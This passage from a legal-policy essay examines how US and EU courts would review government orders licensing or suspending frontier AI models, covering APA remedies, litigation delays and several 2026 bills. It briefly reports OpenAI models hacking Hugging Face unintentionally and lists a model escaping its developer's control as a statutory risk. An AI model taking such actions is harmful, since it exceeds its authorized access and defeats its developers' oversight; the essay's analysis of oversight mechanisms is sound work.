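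The decision gives Congress more reason to write proxies into statutes. Legislators can no longer count on judges to accept an agency's view of an ambiguous phrase, but they can predict how a judge will read "10^26 operations". They could also expressly authorize the agency to set the threshold. Caputo thinks the Supreme Court is shifting power to institutions whose decisions outsiders can understand and attribute to someone, and a number in a statute suits that preference. He does not test whether the Court's recent rulings have changed how agencies or legislators use proxies.

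*Loper Bright* may also make agencies slower to revise their definitions, because judges give less weight to an interpretation that keeps changing. Officials who had settled on a workable proxy would have another reason to keep it.

Overruling Chevron changes nothing where a statute is clear. If Congress covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an agency could not have regulated a model trained with 7 × 10^25 under Chevron either, however dangerous the model was. The change matters when the words around the threshold are unclear. For example, a developer might train the smaller model on the answers of a much larger one, and the agency might want to count the larger model's operations too. Unless Congress has let the agency decide what to count, a judge will now decide whether training on another model's answers is part of a "training run".

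## Court remedies, delay and the review provisions of AI bills

A developer that proves the agency wrong about Model M will usually not get a licence from the court. A reviewing court identifies the error and sends the matter back to the agency to decide again, which is called remand. The Supreme Court explained why in *Federal Power Commission v. Idaho Power* (1952). The Commission had licensed a hydroelectric project on condition that the company's transmission lines carry government power. An appeals court found the conditions unlawful, struck them out and ordered the Commission to issue the licence without them. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court had "usurped an administrative function".

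### What a winning developer gets

Section 706 of the APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful action, so judges normally cancel a flawed decision, which lawyers call vacatur, and return it to the agency. Sometimes they leave the decision in force while the agency repairs it. Under the D.C. Circuit's test from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), judges weigh the seriousness of the error and the likelihood that the agency can fix it against the disruption that cancelling would cause. In that case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had badly explained the annual fees it charged its licensees, but the court left the fees in place because the Commission might well justify them and refunds would be messy.

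Vacating a refusal changes little for the developer, because the application becomes pending again and releasing the model remains illegal, as selling the e-cigarettes did in *NicQuid*.

A developer that challenges only a condition of its licence risks losing the licence itself. Suppose the agency approved Model M for vetted customers and the developer persuaded a court that the vetting requirement was arbitrary. The court would ask whether the agency would have granted the licence without that requirement. If the agency would have refused, the court would have to cancel the licence too, and the developer would lose its existing customers.

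Vacatur matters most when a safety group challenges an approval, because it would take Model M off the market. But businesses might depend on the model by the time the court ruled, so a court that found only a gap in the explanation could easily remand the approval without vacating it. If the developer had already published the weights, vacating the approval would achieve almost nothing.

Courts occasionally order an agency to grant approval. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), a federal judge in New York told the FDA to make emergency contraceptive pills available without a prescription or age limit. He had sent the case back to the agency in 2009 after finding that it had acted in bad faith. FDA scientists had since concluded that the pills were safe without a prescription at any age, but the health secretary had overruled them. A developer would need a similarly one-sided record, which the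 trial of 60 volunteers does not provide.

The developer also cannot recover the money it lost in the meantime, because the APA lets people sue the government only for relief "other than money damages".

### Why a suspension and a refusal differ

Section 705 of the APA also lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action, or "preserve status or rights", until it finishes its review. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court said judges should consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies.

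If the agency has suspended a model that people already use, a stay puts it back on the market at once. But if the agency has refused to approve an unreleased model, a stay only makes the application undecided again, and the law still forbids release. Congress intended this limit. The House committee that reported the APA in 1946 wrote that section 705 "would not permit a court to grant an initial license".

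E-cigarette companies were selling their products without permission because the FDA had held off enforcing the law. When the Fifth Circuit stayed the FDA's refusal of Triton's products in October 2021, the company returned to that position, which was very valuable to a business with stock on the shelves. A frontier AI developer could be in a similar position when a licensing law first took effect, if Congress let existing models stay available until the agency had ruled on them.

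A frontier developer may also struggle to prove irreparable harm. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit said that lost money ordinarily counts only if the loss threatens the company's existence, though judges disagree about whether this applies to losses that the challenger can never recover from the government. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would survive the refusal of Model M. A small customer such as Legion might prove irreparable harm more easily.

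Section 705 allows a court to attach conditions to a stay. A judge who doubted the suspension of Model M but worried about the upper end of the trial's range could let the developer resume serving customers from its own computers while forbidding it to publish the weights. The judge could reverse that order if the government later won.

### How long cases take

| Dispute | First interim ruling | Ruling on the merits |
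|---|---|---|
| Anthropic v. Pentagon, San Francisco | 17 days, measures blocked | 171 days |
| Anthropic v. Pentagon, D.C. Circuit | 30 days, stay refused | About 200 days, on an expedited schedule |
| TikTok's challenge to the law on its sale | None before the merits | 7 months in the D.C. Circuit, just over 8 to the Supreme Court |
| Triton's refused e-cigarettes | About six weeks, stay granted | 42 months to the Supreme Court, with one question still open |

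These times run from the filing of the suit, except Triton's, which runs from the refusal. The two fastest results on the merits came from courts that treated the disputes as urgent.

Developers can replace frontier models before a court rules. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The June order applied to its successor, Mythos 5, and by December AISI was publishing results for Mythos 5.2. A developer that sued over a refusal in April and won 200 days later would be entitled to a new decision about a model it had already replaced.

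An invented example shows what the delay costs. Suppose Model M would earn $200 million in its first month, and 15% less in each month after that because rivals catch up whether or not it is on sale. Without any delay it would earn about $1.3 billion in all. The share of that revenue lost after t months off the market is

1 − 0.85^t

A developer loses about 9% of the total if it waits 17 days and 65% if it waits six and a half months. If the agency then takes four months to repeat its trial and approves the model, the developer has lost 82% by then, despite winning in court.

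Mark and Scher identify the mismatch between official timetables and AI progress as the largest obstacle to approval regulation, mainly because rule-making is slow. Litigation adds a comparable delay. The outcome for a model depends largely on its legal status while the case is pending, so the most important provision in an AI bill may be the one that determines whether the model stays available during that time.

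### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, does not require developers to get approval before release. Its main control over a model is an emergency order, with which the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that six members introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. The bill had not moved further by September.

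The Secretary can issue a 45-day provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for this. A final order requires a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must include its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must end it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing within the department, where the Secretary must justify the order.

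Only the federal district court in Washington can review an order, and its decision can be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives no standard of review. If the statute has none either, the APA's defaults would apply, and judges would have to decide whether the hearing was formal enough for the substantial-evidence test. Either way, they would interpret "imminent" for themselves, since the bill defines that term and gives the department only narrow power to make rules.

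These provisions would be hard to apply to Model M. The bill defines catastrophic risk to include help "not otherwise publicly available" with making a biological weapon, so the Secretary would need to compare Model M with models already on the market. The Secretary would also need evidence about the real task, not just the harmless stand-in. A cautious official could probably justify a 45-day provisional order on the trial results, because it requires only a preliminary view, but a 90-day order would be much harder to defend.

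A provisional and a final order together last 135 days, less than it took either court to rule on Anthropic's designation. An order would therefore usually expire before a judgment, and a developer that still wanted a judgment would have to rely on the exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The main dispute would be over whether to stay the order in the first few weeks. A developer that ignored the order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and PRIA's *FRONTIER Act* adds that the Attorney General could sue to enforce the order in the same Washington court, which would have to act quickly. Deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

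The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another order like the one of June 2026, because Commerce could say it was controlling exports on national security grounds. A developer would reply that the danger was the same whatever the department called it. The drafters could avoid that argument by mentioning export controls.

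### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft would give the decision to a judge. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating it to lawmakers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

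To suspend a model, Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, which could order a suspension for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be imminent, exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators registered with Commerce would examine covered models every 180 days and tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk.

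Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and Commerce would have to make a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's report (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would have to read the 60-volunteer trial and decide what it showed, rather than ask, as is usual under *Baltimore Gas*, whether an expert agency's reading of uncertain science was reasonable. The model would stay on sale in the meantime.

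Critics objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the court to consider the harm a suspension would cause to the developer, users and the public, but does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. He also noted that the draft would prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

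*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar for using this power must not be so high that nobody uses it. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state law so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

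Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety because an ordinary workplace danger cannot cause a permanent loss of human control. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that workplace law is faster than the reply suggests. When the Labor Secretary asks a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, the judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer. That order lasts at most five days, so the employer is soon heard. A similar provision would answer much of the criticism while leaving the decision with a judge.

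Whether the draft would make a model harder to stop than it is today depends on which powers one counts. No federal law in force gives officials a general power to halt a domestic release, so a court petition would be a new option. But the draft would remove whatever power state courts have to stop a model. Cimino's statement about export controls is also hard to reconcile with a clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model. Commerce could argue that its June letter suspended nothing, since it only required a licence and Anthropic chose to switch the models off, but a judge might not accept that argument.

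Calvin's concern about one-sided harms is serious, but the problem is easy to fix. A judge would balance the harms only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties, and would naturally count those casualties. Still, a developer's lawyers would argue that Congress wanted only the harms it listed to be weighed. Adding "or from refusing the order" would rule out that argument.

### Other proposals

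The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its bipartisan sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face without anyone intending it. The government can meet a test of capability much more easily than a test of imminent risk, because a model can be capable of harm that nobody is about to cause. Unless the bill provides otherwise, a developer would challenge the order under the APA, and Homeland Security would need only a reasonable case that the model had the capability.

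In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond his company's draft by proposing that the government be able to block risky training, and that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An order blocking training would be hard to defend on test results, since the model would not exist yet. A fixed waiting period would be far easier to defend, because the agency would have to show only that the new model was much stronger, not that it was dangerous, and the wait would normally end before any lawsuit over it was decided.

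*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new review agency built around the government's existing testing centre. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly in parallel with the developer's own testing. If someone reported an acute threat from a model already in use, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Its response could range from requiring a patch to restricting access, depending on the fault, and courts would review the result.

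Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would only verify one specific claim against test results it already held, not evaluate the model from scratch. This limited check is plausible for a jailbreak like the one reported in June, because a second team can try the same technique and see whether it works. It would not help with Model M, because nobody can yet validate a finding that a model helps novices commit mass murder. Rasser would let no restriction continue without an "independently validated finding", so a model that raised such doubts would be released.

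| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | New review agency |
| What must be shown | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | A validated security finding |
| Who has the burden | Secretary | Commerce | Government |
| Time limits | 45 days, then 90, renewable | First 45 days | 72 hours, then 30 days |
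| Model's position meanwhile | Off the market once ordered | Available until the judge rules | Restricted while the agency checks |
| Court's role | Review in Washington, then D.C. Circuit | Decides without deference | Reviews the agency's decision |

The Senate may take a different approach. In September, Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on a bill about catastrophic risks, but its text was not yet public.

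All three proposals in the table put the burden of proof on the government, so they are best suited to dangers that someone can demonstrate, such as a working exploit or a model that has escaped its developer's network. An inconclusive trial like Model M's would seldom justify more than a short order under any of them.

### Drafting for weak tests

Congress could write a statute that holds up in court before anyone has validated a test, though each choice has a cost.

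The simplest choice is to let the agency define catastrophic risk and set the pass mark, which would restore much of the deference that agencies lost when Chevron was overruled. None of the current texts goes that far. The FRONTIER Act defines the risk in the statute and leaves officials to set minimum requirements for safety plans and auditors. Anthropic's draft leaves them even less to decide. Nat Purser of the AI auditing institute AVERI said that if Congress displaces state laws, it should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". But even an agency with full power to set a 25-point limit would need evidence to show where Model M stood in relation to it.

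If the applicant bears the burden of proof, doubt caused by missing evidence counts against release. This works only where the developer needs permission, so it suits a licensing law better than an emergency power. The burden might be one that no developer could ever meet. To prevent that, a statute could state how confident the agency must be and require it, when it refuses a model, to say what further evidence would be enough. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to specify when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model, because the developer's due process claim depends on that.

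A statute can also make uncertainty a ground for action. The chemicals law under which EPA banned asbestos has done this for new chemicals since Congress amended it in 2016. EPA must make a finding before a company starts production. If it finds that the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects, it must limit the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. An AI agency with the same option would not have to claim that Model M was dangerous. It could find that a trial whose lowest and highest plausible results were 46 points apart did not allow a reasoned evaluation, and a challenger would struggle to show that this finding was arbitrary.

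Congress might require agencies to state the range of credible estimates and the main reasons for doubt. That requirement would have made the weaker of the two letters refusing Model M unlawful on its face, and it would discourage agencies from presenting a policy choice as a measurement. But each required finding is one more that an agency might omit, as the Pentagon did in its notices to Congress about Anthropic. A short list of findings that bear directly on the decision would therefore protect the agency better than a long one.

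Expiry dates limit the damage from a mistaken approval or refusal. A refusal of Model M could lapse after six months unless the agency renewed it in light of a larger trial, which would give officials a reason to run one. The FRONTIER Act requires a "fresh finding" for each renewal, but this does not clearly require new evidence, so the Secretary might repeatedly issue the same finding based on the same 60 volunteers. Requiring "a finding based on evidence gathered since the last order" would close that gap, but a model would then be released if testers did not gather new evidence in time.

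A temporary approval may last beyond its expiry date. Under section 558(c) of the APA, when a licensee applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the old licence does not expire until the agency decides. A developer with a six-month approval could therefore keep selling its model for as long as the agency took to decide on the renewal. If Congress wants an approval to end on its expiry date, it has to override that rule.

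Congress could shorten the litigation too. The law on TikTok sent challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, while the FRONTIER Act sends them first to a district court and allows an appeal. A court reviewing an administrative record seldom needs to hear witnesses, so the district court's advantage in hearing them matters little here. Letting challengers petition the court of appeals directly, with a deadline for its ruling, would save months. A deadline for the agency's new decision after a remand would save more.

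### Trump v. Slaughter and an independent AI agency

Rasser wants the heads of his agency to serve fixed, staggered terms, so that no president can take it over or turn it against a company. Three weeks before he published, the Supreme Court made that protection largely unenforceable. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without any of the causes its statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Court held 6–3 that Congress cannot require a president to have cause before removing someone who exercises the president's power. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected the members of such commissions.

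The rule covers the members of any multi-member agency that exercises executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Licensing or suspending a frontier model would almost certainly count as executive power. Congress could still give AI commissioners staggered seven-year terms, but a president could dismiss any of them at any time. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve and the federal courts. An AI regulator resembles the Federal Trade Commission far more than either.

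A testing body without power over developers has better prospects. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could set up an evaluator that reports to legislators and publishes its findings, and leave the decision to a department under the president. The evaluator's report would go into the administrative record, and officials who rejected it would have to explain why, as the Commerce Secretary had to when he overrode the Census Bureau. Congress probably could not require the evaluator's consent for every order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

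*Slaughter* strengthens the case for Anthropic's approach in one respect. A federal judge has life tenure, so no president can dismiss the person who decides whether to suspend a model. That protects developers against politically motivated suspensions, but it leaves the public unprotected if a president prefers not to act, because only Commerce can file the petition and the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary.

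The ruling still allows Congress to require written findings, ban officials from taking jobs with the companies they regulate, and fund the agency separately. Written findings now matter more because, if a president can dismiss a regulator for refusing to suspend a rival's model, a court that reads the regulator's reasons may be the only outside check on whether the model was the real concern.

### The European Union

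Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. No US agency holds this power. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, and can require risk reduction when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls the measure a request, but a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

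A provider would challenge the measure in the EU's General Court, and could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Where a decision involves complex scientific or technical judgements, the judges ask whether the Commission made a "manifest error of assessment". This standard resembles American deference at the frontiers of science, but the judges must still examine the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required them to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. For fines under the AI Act, the court has full power to substitute its own figure.

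The closest precedent is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). EU governments had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because bacteria might become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to people. Scientists had not shown that this happened, and the EU's own expert committee thought the evidence did not justify a ban. The General Court upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities could act before science had established the risk if the risk was more than hypothetical and they had assessed it as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed. They could also depart from their experts' advice if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific weight.

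Under that standard, the Commission might find it easier to defend a restriction on Model M than a US Secretary who had to prove imminent catastrophic risk. The trial gives some scientific basis for concern, and the Commission could explain why it would not wait for a larger trial. But a provider that won would again get only an annulment, since EU judges cannot order the Commission to clear a model. The provider could not count on a quick remedy either. Pfizer failed to have the ban suspended while it sued, and the judgment came almost four years after the ban.
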